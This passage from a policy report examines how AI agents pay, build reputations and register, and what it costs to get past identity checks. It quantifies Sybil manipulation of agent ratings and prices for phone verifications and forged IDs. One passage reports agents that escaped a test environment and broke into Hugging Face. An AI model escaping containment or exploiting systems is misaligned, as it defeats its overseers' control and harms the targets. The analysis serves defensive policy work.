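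A small developer may be able to avoid the expense by building on an already approved platform. The platform would then decide what the developer's agent may do, and could withdraw access. This may suit a three-person firm selling a shopping assistant, but not one that wants to compete with the platform.

Five fraudsters may not need certification, because they can use a mainstream assistant that a large company has already had approved and pay with their own cards or somebody else's. The certification requirement would burden an honest developer more than it burdens them. Purchase monitoring and the bank's decision on each payment could still stop them.

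### Paying from a software wallet

A software wallet is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys, which a program can create for itself in a fraction of a second. If the wallet contains stablecoins, which are tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, an agent can use it to pay any website that supports x402.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the study of the ERC-8004 feedback system, explains how an x402 payment works. An agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast. The site responds with a price and the web's "Payment Required" code, 402. The agent signs an authorisation that states the payer, the recipient, the amount, a time limit and a one-time number, which prevents anyone from collecting the payment twice. It then repeats its request with the authorisation. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain,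 usually to move USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

The seller learns that a wallet has paid but not who controls it. The seller has little need to know, because it gets its money before delivering and the buyer can't ask a card company for a refund. The buyer therefore risks paying and getting nothing.

Escrow can reduce this risk. One service holds the buyer's payment while the seller does the work. If the parties have chosen an evaluator, the evaluator inspects the result. The service then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. But *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may set minimums as high as a dollar, which makes no sense for a one-cent purchase.

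Most x402 purchases are about that small. Ramji and colleagues collected 66,073,201 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. In total, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers $6.1 million. The median payment was one cent and the average about nine cents. x402 is still a small market for cheap digital services. The card companies' announcement cites a McKinsey projection that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases in 2030, but that is a scenario, not a measurement.

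### A registry that anyone may join

A buyer that pays first needs a way to judge sellers. ERC-8004 provides one that has no approval step. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing the agent, and its reputation registry stores feedback. A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains in the study.

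The researchers collected every registration and feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the system's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few looked usable. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

Bulk registration was common on Ethereum, where 446 transactions created 15,607 agents. It isn't always a sign of abuse. On Base, one platform's account received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

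The reputation registry's only rule against cheating is that an agent's owner or operator may not rate the agent. An owner can get around this by opening another wallet. To find such wallets, the researchers looked up which address had first sent each reviewer the cryptocurrency needed to pay network fees. They then traced these payments further back and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source.

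| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback flagged as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds does not prove shared control. For example, an exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first coins. The researchers excluded funds from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but an exchange can also pay out from an ordinary wallet.

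The reviewers' behaviour makes it much more likely that the largest groups were coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of that chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in most of them. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of those wallets then became inactive.

Proof of payment did not help, since the study flagged 713 of the 770 Base records that claimed it. The study attributes this to reviewers being able to write anything in the payment field, but its own data suggest another explanation. Of the 770 records, 669 gave a payment number that matched a real transaction, so at least 612 of the flagged records pointed to real payments. Almost all the money went into one shared escrow account, which makes it hard to tell which registered agent was eventually paid.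 Even a real payment is weak evidence of a genuine customer, because a group that pays its own agent gets most of the money back.

The scoring method is also fragile. The registry's summary function averages the feedback and accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero, for the price of a single record.

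Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent this but would not help much, because most agents have few ratings. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one extra rating of 100 to raise its average to 90. The financial stakes were also low. Among agents on Base with payments the researchers could attribute, the median had received 70 cents in total.

The study recommends using medians, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and making feedback cost more as more money depends on it. It also recommends limiting the influence of each person or organisation instead of each wallet, either by grouping wallets that share a funder or by using an attested identity. Using an attested identity would add an identity check to a registry designed to work without one. The field still has time to make such changes, since *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written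 specifically for agents were final.

### Payment history in place of identity

Ramji and colleagues propose Anduin, a system that rates sellers by payments already on the blockchain, so nobody has to register, write a review or show a credential. A seller's rating differs for each buyer, based on where that buyer already spends money. Several of the researchers work at Circle, the company that issues USDC.

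Say Ana's agent has paid a weather service $4. Ben's agent has paid $8 to the same weather service and $8 to a map service that Ana's agent has never used. Clara's has paid $1 to each. Anduin treats Ben's and Clara's spending as references for the map service, and has three ways of adding them up:

- The strict version never lets the total exceed what Ana's agent has spent, so the map service scores 4.
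- The summed version applies Ana's $4 to each customer separately. Ben contributes 4 and Clara contributes 1, making 5.
- The amplified version multiplies Ana's $4 by the number of customers who used both services and lets them share the result. The map service then scores 8.

Now suppose five people set up a fake map service and a thousand wallets to pay it. Those payments return to the group, minus fees, but they don't affect the rating that Ana's agent sees, because none of the wallets has paid the weather service. To count as references, the wallets must spend money at businesses that Ana's agent already uses and the group doesn't own. Ramji and colleagues prove that if the group spends m dollars there, then in all three versions

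score of the fake service ≤ m

however many wallets the group creates.

The tests of Anduin used 813 buyers who later bought from an established seller they hadn't used before. One test measured how often each method would have ranked that seller first. Another calculated the cheapest way for an attacker to put a fake seller in front of all 813 buyers.

| Ranking method | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
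|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers who paid the seller | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent there by customers with a seller in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of customers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version is about as accurate as counting shared customers, but manipulating it costs $8,259, which is 23 times as much. This cost is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days. An attacker would have to take more than $8,259 from them to profit, which would deter many small frauds.

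The protection is much weaker against an attacker who doesn't need to rank first for every buyer. Ranking in the top 25 for every buyer costs $554. Ranking first for only the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, costs $291. One successful fraud against that buyer could cover the attacker's cost, so Anduin would not hold back a group that targets the largest buyers.

The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. A group could make this assumption false by running a cheap, reliable weather service for a few months. The calculation also treats money spent at honest sellers as lost, although the group receives the services it paid for and may have a use for them.

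Another difficulty is that Anduin needs a payment history. Of 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days before the test, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and the 813 come from that group. A new buyer gets no ratings, though Ramji and colleagues suggest it could start from a list of approved sellers. A new seller has no rating until a buyer who shares a provider with someone else pays it.

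### A ceiling on losses

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much buyers can lose to dishonest sellers. Agents extend trust to one another in fixed amounts of money. A smart contract allows a payment only if the chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity to cover the full amount. It reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the result. A good or neutral report frees the capacity, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

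To see how this limits Sybil attacks, imagine that honest agents extend two links of $10 each to members of a fraud ring. The ring can create ten thousand more identities and declare any amount of trust among them. But every payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the two original links, so at any moment the most the honest buyers can have at risk is

$10 + $10 = $20

A malicious buyer could try to use up honest sellers' capacity with false complaints. AgentValve makes this expensive by requiring the buyer to gain trust first, through real payments to honest sellers. If a chain may have at most H links, then

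capacity destroyed ≤ (H − 1) × money paid to honest sellers

With a maximum of four links, an attacker can still destroy more capacity than it pays for, but at most $300 for every $100 of payments.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, along with artificial payment data. With up to 10,000 false identities, buyers' exposure stayed within the limit. In tests designed to waste capacity, the damage reached but did not exceed the predicted maximum. These results follow largely from the design, so they confirm that the software works but give little evidence of how many honest sales the limits would block in a real market.

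Approving a common payment with AgentValve cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees. To reduce fees, AgentValve finds the chains of trust outside the blockchain and uses the contract only to verify them. It also stores a short fingerprint of each reservation instead of the details of every link, which cut the cost by up to 40.8%. The fee is still 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment, so AgentValve makes sense for a $50 purchase but not for a one-cent forecast.

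AgentValve also assumes a set of honest founding members, called TrustRoots, which extend the first links of trust. A new seller pays a fee to get its first link from one of them. Somebody has to choose these members, so the system still relies on a small version of Douceur's central authority. AgentValve also wouldn't prevent a seller from behaving well until buyers trusted it and then cheating them all at once, though it would limit the proceeds.

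### From stablecoins to bank money

Anduin and AgentValve protect buyers from sellers with invented reputations. Both would seriously hinder a group trying to profit from a thousand fake shops. Neither helps a cheated buyer find out whom to sue, and neither restricts what a group may buy. Five people who pay through x402 for data, computing power or another agent's work don't need a good reputation, because the seller already has their money.

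Sellers could add their own identity check, such as AgentKit's proof that a human is behind the wallet. The card and stablecoin routes may also become more compatible. Visa said when it launched its protocol that it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402. At present, though, a seller of one-cent forecasts that asked every customer for a credential would probably lose business to one that didn't.

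The most important identity check on the wallet route comes when someone exchanges stablecoins for bank money. People usually do this by selling the coins on an exchange or redeeming them with their issuer, and in the United States and the European Union these businesses generally have to identify their customers. Circle can also freeze USDC held at a particular address. Anyone can inspect payments on a public blockchain, so an investigator may be able to follow money from a thousand wallets to one exchange account, much as the ERC-8004 researchers traced reviewers to their funders. A fraud ring that converts its earnings to bank money therefore runs a real risk of being identified.

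This check comes after the purchases, whereas a card network can refuse a payment before it goes through. The check also traces people without limiting how many agents they run, because one account can collect money from any number of wallets. The group could avoid the check by using someone else's account, finding a less careful exchange, or selling the coins privately for cash.

A group that wants something other than money may never cash out. It still has to obtain stablecoins, and exchanges usually ask buyers for identification, but it may need only a small amount. One member could buy $1,000 of USDC under their own name, which would cover 100,000 one-cent purchases. The exchange would see only an ordinary customer buying a common stablecoin.

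## Government registers of AI agents

Visa's list of approved agents and World's AgentBook are private registers, which affect an agent only at services that choose to check them. A government register could reach further, because a law can require people to join it and others to check it. China and the United States are both considering registers of AI agents, but neither yet requires agents in general to register.

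### What registration means

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know of a person, company, property or product before the person or thing can take part legally in a jurisdiction. A car's registration, for example, is the government's record of the car and its keeper. It differs from the chassis number, which is an identifier that distinguishes the car from others without showing who owns it. It also differs from a driving licence, which is a permission the state grants after a test, and from a hire firm's private list of its cars, which is an inventory.

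An agent can have any of these without the others. NIST's concept paper on agent identity, for example, would help a company list and identify its own agents, but a government wouldn't learn from it that those agents exist.

Hadfield wants governments to register both autonomous agents and the most advanced AI models. Model developers would tell the government in confidence how they trained and tested a model, but would not have to meet any standard. The register of agents would be public, because its main purpose is to help people sue. Companies already have to file an address where they accept legal papers, so a customer can sue one without first tracking down its shareholders. Similarly, if an agent took €800 from Ana for a bicycle and never sent it, she could look the agent up and find out who has to answer her claim.

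Enforcement would fall largely on the people who deal with agents. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. Under Hadfield's proposal, a business would likewise have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. If the government revoked the registration, the agent would quickly lose its customers and suppliers, so the register could work as an off-switch.

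### China's Opinions and identity codes

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the authorities are to "explore" platforms for registering agents. The platforms would manage agents' digital identities, help people find agents, and record what each agent can do. They would also provide information about who developed an agent, how it runs, and any compliance certificates it has. The Opinions don't specify who would have to register or what would happen to an unregistered agent.

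Secondary reports describe the document's legal force differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines, while Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development*, marks it as "adopted". Geopolitechs' commentary says sensitive sectors will face filing requirements, tests and product recalls.

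The text supports a narrower reading, because the Opinions are a policy document that mostly sets out work for officials. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where agents may operate and to apply filing, testing and recalls under the relevant laws and standards. A hospital's agent may therefore face a binding duty under those laws and standards, but not under the Opinions themselves. For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and the rules of online platforms.

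The government also wants agents to spread quickly. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cites a target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. At that scale, officials could not examine each agent by hand, so a compulsory register would have to rely mostly on automatic checks.

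China has separately published technical documents on agent identity. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the national standards body announced seven, the GB/Z 185-2026 series, on 26 June 2026. According to SMM's *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026), they cover identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another and use tools. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026) gives an earlier date, 22 May, for the part on identity codes.

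SMM calls the documents national standards, while SESEC calls them guiding technical documents. In China's system, the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guidance document. These documents are GB/Z, so a developer who ignores the identity code breaks no rule in the series, although a customer could still require the code by contract.

A binding standard may follow. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) instructs technical committees to draft mandatory standards, including one on basic security requirements for agent applications. The committees still have to write that standard and consult on it, and it may or may not require an identity code. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 plan also calls for faster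 work on AI legislation.

Hadfield points out that China already has registration systems for algorithms and chatbots. That gives its regulators useful experience, but a register of chatbot services doesn't show which user sent a particular agent to a shop.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill would make companies that offer AI agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In return, large platforms would have to let the registered companies' agents in. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it is pending before the Senate commerce committee.

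The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft from June, describes how registration would work. Suppose Ana wants an assistant to manage her shopping on a platform with more than 50 million US customers. The assistant's provider would have to register before the assistant could use the platform's interface for agents. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it meets the terms. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.

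The assistant must protect Ana's data, follow her directions, avoid foreseeable harm to her, and keep real-time records that she can see. It may pass her authority to another company's agent only if she specifically allows it, and that agent then has the same duties. This would give the chains of hired agents described earlier a legal rule, but a shop would still need a way to verify each link. If an assistant breaks these duties, the FTC can remove its provider from the register, and it must count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine.

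The proposed register lists providers, so a single entry could cover thousands of agents. DLA Piper (2026) describes a broader register that would also track which agents people have designated. That would make it easier to find the person behind an agent, but it would also give the government a record of which agent belongs to whom.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The rules on registration and duties in the bill's June draft don't explicitly require this. They require the FTC to ensure that a request on a user's behalf is verifiable. That might only mean verifying that Ana's account approved the assistant, regardless of who opened the account.

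The draft allows platforms to refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but doesn't require them to. They can also set reasonable limits on the number of requests an agent makes, and charge a proportionate fee for requests above those limits. These limits could restrain a group with a thousand agents more than registration would.

The draft bill would help some honest small groups. A three-person firm with a registered shopping assistant would gain a right of access to the largest platforms. Tech Policy Press gives Amazon as an example of a covered platform. If Amazon turned a registered agent away on security grounds, it would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. However, a hobbyist who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so she would have to register.

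### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a different bill in the House on 9 September 2026. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding and controlling the AI agents on an organisation's systems, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The organisation would keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them as they work, and be able to cut off their access.

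Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while the standards would be guidance for everyone else. The announcement describes real-time monitoring but doesn't mention a duty to keep logs or a public register. Ana therefore couldn't use an inventory to find the seller of her missing bicycle unless she sued and a court ordered the inventory's owner to disclose it.

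The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and could gain customers from the bill. But the problem they describe is real. If an employee connects an agent to the company's files without telling anyone, the company can't restrict that agent until it finds out.

Both Warner and Gottheimer cite an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped a test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

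A public register would probably not have prevented this. The agents got in through security flaws, which they could exploit without being registered, and OpenAI identified itself without a register. Close monitoring inside the laboratory suits the problem better, because more than 1,200 agents were exchanging messages on an unapproved message board.

### Werbach's three tiers

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register that owners would want to join. It borrows from company law, which usually gives people who register a company limited liability, meaning they risk only the money they put into it. Courts can remove this protection, or "pierce the veil", when owners abuse the company.

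The lowest tier gives an agent a unique identifier so that the legal system can recognise it. The middle tier records specified attributes and gives the registrant legal protection. In the top tier, the registrant must also use a program on a blockchain to post a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims. To resolve disputes, it must adopt a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read. Werbach's register would run on a blockchain, like the open registries described earlier, but an entry in it would have legal consequences, which theirs do not.

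An invented example shows the incentive. Ben's firm runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of €500,000. If registration capped the firm's liability at €50,000, its expected annual bill would fall by

0.02 × (€500,000 − €50,000) = €9,000

The firm would gain from registering if this cost less than €9,000 a year. The calculation assumes that a victim can find the firm and win in court. More generally, if p is the yearly chance of a loss L, B is the cap, and q is the chance that a victim can make the owner pay, the cap is worth

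q × p × (L − B)

A fraud ring that hides well has a q close to zero, so limited liability is worth almost nothing to it. Registering would also make the ring easier to find, which would raise q. If the ring were caught, a court would probably pierce the veil and remove the cap on its liability. Werbach's incentive therefore mainly attracts owners who expect the law to reach them.

The cap also moves losses onto victims. If Ben's agent causes the €500,000 loss, the victim recovers €50,000 from the firm and must bear the other €450,000 or claim it from an insurer. Werbach argues that registration would give insurers the information they need, so a market for AI insurance could grow without government mandates. This is plausible for common errors, such as wrong bookings, because insurers can learn from past claims, but it is less convincing for rare and very large losses.

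Others would put the agent inside a company. Fortune (2026) published an argument for Delaware's proposed "artificial intelligence company", which would give people harmed by an AI system a defined party to claim against. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that in the A-corp proposal discussed earlier, the digital key that identifies a company's agents would also control its assets. An agent without the key couldn't spend the company's money, but it could still act outside the company.

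An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) doubts whether legal personality is the answer. It argues that corporations, religious endowments and even rivers with legal status have always acted through human officeholders, who could be legally questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that role. A new kind of company wouldn't solve this unless its register also named a real person whom a court could reach.

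### How the European register differs

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to be registered, depending on their purpose. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of a system that sorts job applications or judges creditworthiness will have to register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. Public bodies that use such systems will have to register as well.

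This could help a rejected job applicant learn about the software that assessed her. It would be less useful for tracing an agent, because one entry covers all running copies of a product, and private users generally aren't listed. Ana's shopping assistant wouldn't be listed because shopping is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

| Scheme | Who registers | What it records | Who can look it up | What happens to an unregistered agent |
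|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's planned platforms | Not yet settled | Identity, abilities, developer, certificates | Not yet settled, though a search service is planned | The Opinions set no penalty |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | Providers of agents that use large platforms' interfaces | The provider and its compliance | The registration clause doesn't specify | Platforms may refuse it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; each organisation keeps an inventory | Agents on its systems and who is behind them | The organisation | The organisation can block it |
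| Werbach's register | Owners who choose to join | An identifier, then attributes, then a bond and a dispute contract | Courts at least | Its owner gets no liability cap |
| EU database | Providers of listed high-risk systems and public bodies using them | Provider, purpose and status | Mostly public, except for areas such as policing and border control | Its provider breaks the law by selling it |

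### An agent on private hardware

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Five people can run such a model on their own computers and use free software to turn it into an agent, without telling anyone. Because no company runs the model for them, none is in a position to register the agent or notice what it does.

A government could make it a crime to run an unregistered agent, but it would have no practical way to find one on a computer in someone's flat. A group that rents computers runs a greater risk, because the cloud company knows who its customers are and a law could require the company to ask them about registration. The company would still have to distinguish agents from the other software its customers run.

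Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads an open-weight model for internal use. Her proposal for models focuses on frontier models, and she considered the open-weight models of the time too small to count compared with GPT-4. Size is a poor guide because developers keep making smaller models more capable, and Hadfield accepts that these may eventually need regulation.

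In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent legal register that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. They warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability if governments act too slowly. A small group doesn't need agents with that ability, because its members can copy an agent's files themselves. Blycha and colleagues list participants who are outside the framework as one of the limits of their design.

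A register can affect the group only when its agents buy, post, log in or otherwise deal with someone else. An agent on private hardware can write malicious code, search published software for flaws, or sort through stolen documents without anyone asking for its registration.

### What refusing unregistered agents requires

Defenders of registers reply that most valuable activity involves someone else. If shops, banks and social networks refused unregistered agents, a group could keep its agent private but couldn't do much with it. Hadfield's off-switch is based on this idea. The reply is a good one for aims that depend on other people's services.

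A service is more likely to refuse unregistered agents if most honest agents have registered. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop and ten of them, all unregistered, belong to fraudsters. If half of the other 990 have registered, refusing unregistered agents turns away 495 honest agents to stop ten dishonest ones. If 99% have registered, the shop turns away only about ten honest agents. Early on, a shop has a strong commercial reason to admit everyone, so the register may need a legal duty to register or some other benefit to get started. The AI AGENT Act offers providers one such benefit, access to platforms.

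The example also assumes that an unregistered agent identifies itself as an agent. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill doesn't address agents that control a user's own browser and visit a platform as the user. The bill provides for a separate entrance for agents, where the platform can check registration, but agents can still use the entrance for humans. Any credential check that applies only to agents has the same gap.

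The service must also check that the registration a visiting agent presents belongs to that agent. Signed requests like those in Visa's system could show this. The June draft directs NIST to find or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status.

That status also has to be current. If a shop downloaded the register once a day, an agent that bought something every minute could make up to 1,440 more purchases after the government revoked its registration. Hadfield suggests that a buyer might check a model's registration every time it calls the model. Checking agents this way would close the gap, but it would make trade depend on a government computer being available and could leave a detailed record of who dealt with whom.

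AI Frontiers published a proposal for a voluntary register run by a third party. The other party to a transaction would decide how much information to ask for, depending on the risk. As in Lin and colleagues' design, a neutral body could keep the principal's details private until a legal process required their release. But because the check is voluntary, a group can avoid it by finding enough sellers willing to skip it.

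Compulsory schemes also have gaps in coverage. Warner's bill concerns platforms with more than 50 million US customers, so a group could look for smaller or foreign services that never check. Those services are of little use to a group that needs an audience only one large social network has, but a group that wants to rent a server or buy stolen data needs only one willing seller.

Refusing unregistered agents also achieves little if the register admits almost anyone. The June draft doesn't say whether a provider that submits its own statement of compliance can start work before the evaluation. If it can, a group could operate for up to 180 days before being evaluated, and then return through a new company. With four companies in turn, it could operate for almost two years, unless platforms noticed the fraud and shut its agents out sooner. To prevent this, the FTC would have to identify the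 people behind each provider and refuse those it had already removed. Even then, a group of five could use a different member each time.

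## What it costs to get past an identity check

A group of five that has used up its own five names needs other people's. It can forge a pass by making a false document, face or credential. It can buy a pass that someone else obtained, paying once and then controlling it outright. It can rent one by paying the real holder to use a valid credential that stays in the holder's name. Or it can hire a front, a person who appears as the account's owner in an interview or at a counter while somebody else directs the account.

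AI has made forging cheaper wherever the check relies on a picture. It has much less effect on the price of the other three, because a language model doesn't lower the cost of a SIM card or of paying a willing stranger. AI mainly cuts the cost of running the accounts afterwards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. If each account is now more useful to its owner, buyers may be willing to pay more for one, so better AI could even raise these prices.

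### Forged documents and faces

A forgery costs more if the check requires a physical card than if it accepts a picture of one. *SoK* (2023), a study of how to verify that online users are real, distinct and where they claim to be, prices a fake identity card at $200 and a fake credit card at $25 to $300. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a website was selling images of fake identity documents for $15 each and claimed to generate them with AI.

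Criminals also sell pictures of real documents. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach*, reported in September that more than 170 million scans were for sale, allegedly from a breach at a company that scans identity cards. A scan of a real document can be more useful than a forgery because the name and number on it match the official record.

A scan is only a photograph, so it fails a check that requires a moving face. AI tools can fake the face too, which is partly why Veriff, the verification company, no longer considers a live face check sufficient. But these tools don't help with a mobile driving licence or a World ID, which rely on cryptography, so a group that has to pass either check will usually find it cheaper to pay a real holder.

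### A phone check for ten cents

Most platforms text a code to each new user, and vendors sell access to numbers that can receive one. The best evidence on prices comes from a Cambridge group's study in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the group found 17 vendors and built the index from large ones that publish both their prices and their stock. Each average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications available. The averages therefore reflect asking prices, and a large unsold stock of cheap numbers lowers them.

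The table gives the averages for the year to July 2025, with the cost of 10,000 verifications at each price.

| Country | Average price of one verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |

Prices also vary by platform. According to the University of Cambridge, the worldwide average price was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. It was 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

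The listed price understates what a working account costs, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a vendor gives no refunds, the cost of a working account is

price ÷ success rate

At the average American price of 26 cents, that comes to $1.24 with the worse vendor and at most 29 cents with the better one. Much of the difference depends on whether the number is virtual or tied to a physical SIM card, since many platforms now block virtual numbers.

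Paying for a verification also gets the buyer only a new account with no followers or history. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined about 38,000 established accounts that were for sale. The median price was $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, thousands of times the price of a verification. Around 30% of the accounts were created before 2020. A stricter sign-up check would not affect these accounts unless the platform also applied it to existing users, and it might make the accounts more valuable.

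### Before an election

The Cambridge group looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. It found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

Its explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone trying to influence voters in Poland, for example, would want a Polish number, while a Facebook account can come from anywhere. This explanation fits the pattern, although prices can't show who was buying or why.

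At the worldwide average price, a 15% rise adds about $1,500 to the cost of 10,000 WhatsApp accounts. The rise is a useful warning that somebody may be preparing a campaign, but it would hardly deter anyone with a serious interest in the result.

### Do stricter rules raise the price?

A verification costs 49 times as much in Japan as in the United Kingdom, and 32 times as much in Australia. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. It doesn't separate the two causes, and the figures compare different countries, not one country before and after a rule change. Still, the gap is so large that the rules probably account for a good part of it.

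The higher price protects a platform only if the attacker needs a local number. If a platform treats numbers from all countries alike, the attacker can buy the cheapest. A group that wants to pass as Japanese on WhatsApp has to pay for a Japanese number, but on Facebook it can buy a Russian verification for a few cents and write in Japanese. The Cambridge researchers suggest that platforms label each account with its country of origin, as X now does, but acknowledge that many vendors already sell ways around such labels.

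Vendors can also spread the cost of a SIM card over many sales. Anton Dek, one of the study's leaders, says a single card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from sales for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. The $4.93 average in Japan may therefore be much less than a Japanese SIM card costs.

Maleki and colleagues describe this sharing problem. They cite an earlier study of Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers that supported five or more accounts. They also find that the lowest reported market price for an account is below the minimum cost of giving each account its own number, which suggests that sellers reuse numbers.

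Their preferred remedy is to limit how many accounts can share a number. If the limit is low enough, an attacker must pay the full price for each account, while an honest person with one account pays no more than before. Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations, relaxed a similar limit in 2023, when it raised the number of relays allowed at one network address from two to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, that change reduced the cost of a certain attack by between 8% and 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

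One platform's limit doesn't stop a SIM card from being used again elsewhere. Facebook can allow only one account per phone number, but it can't see whether the same number has verified accounts at Uber and Tinder. The platforms would have to compare their users' numbers to find out, which would harm everyone else's privacy.

### Bans and seizures of SIM farms

Several governments have acted against SIM farms, which are banks of devices holding thousands of SIM cards. The clearest effect so far was in Russia, where a new law banned people from registering accounts for others. By September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. The ban removed the cheapest of the five countries in the table from the market. But vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries, so buyers who didn't need a Russian number could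 use one of those.

In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. The British price of 10 cents is an average over a year that fell mostly before the law passed, and the law had not yet taken effect when the study appeared.

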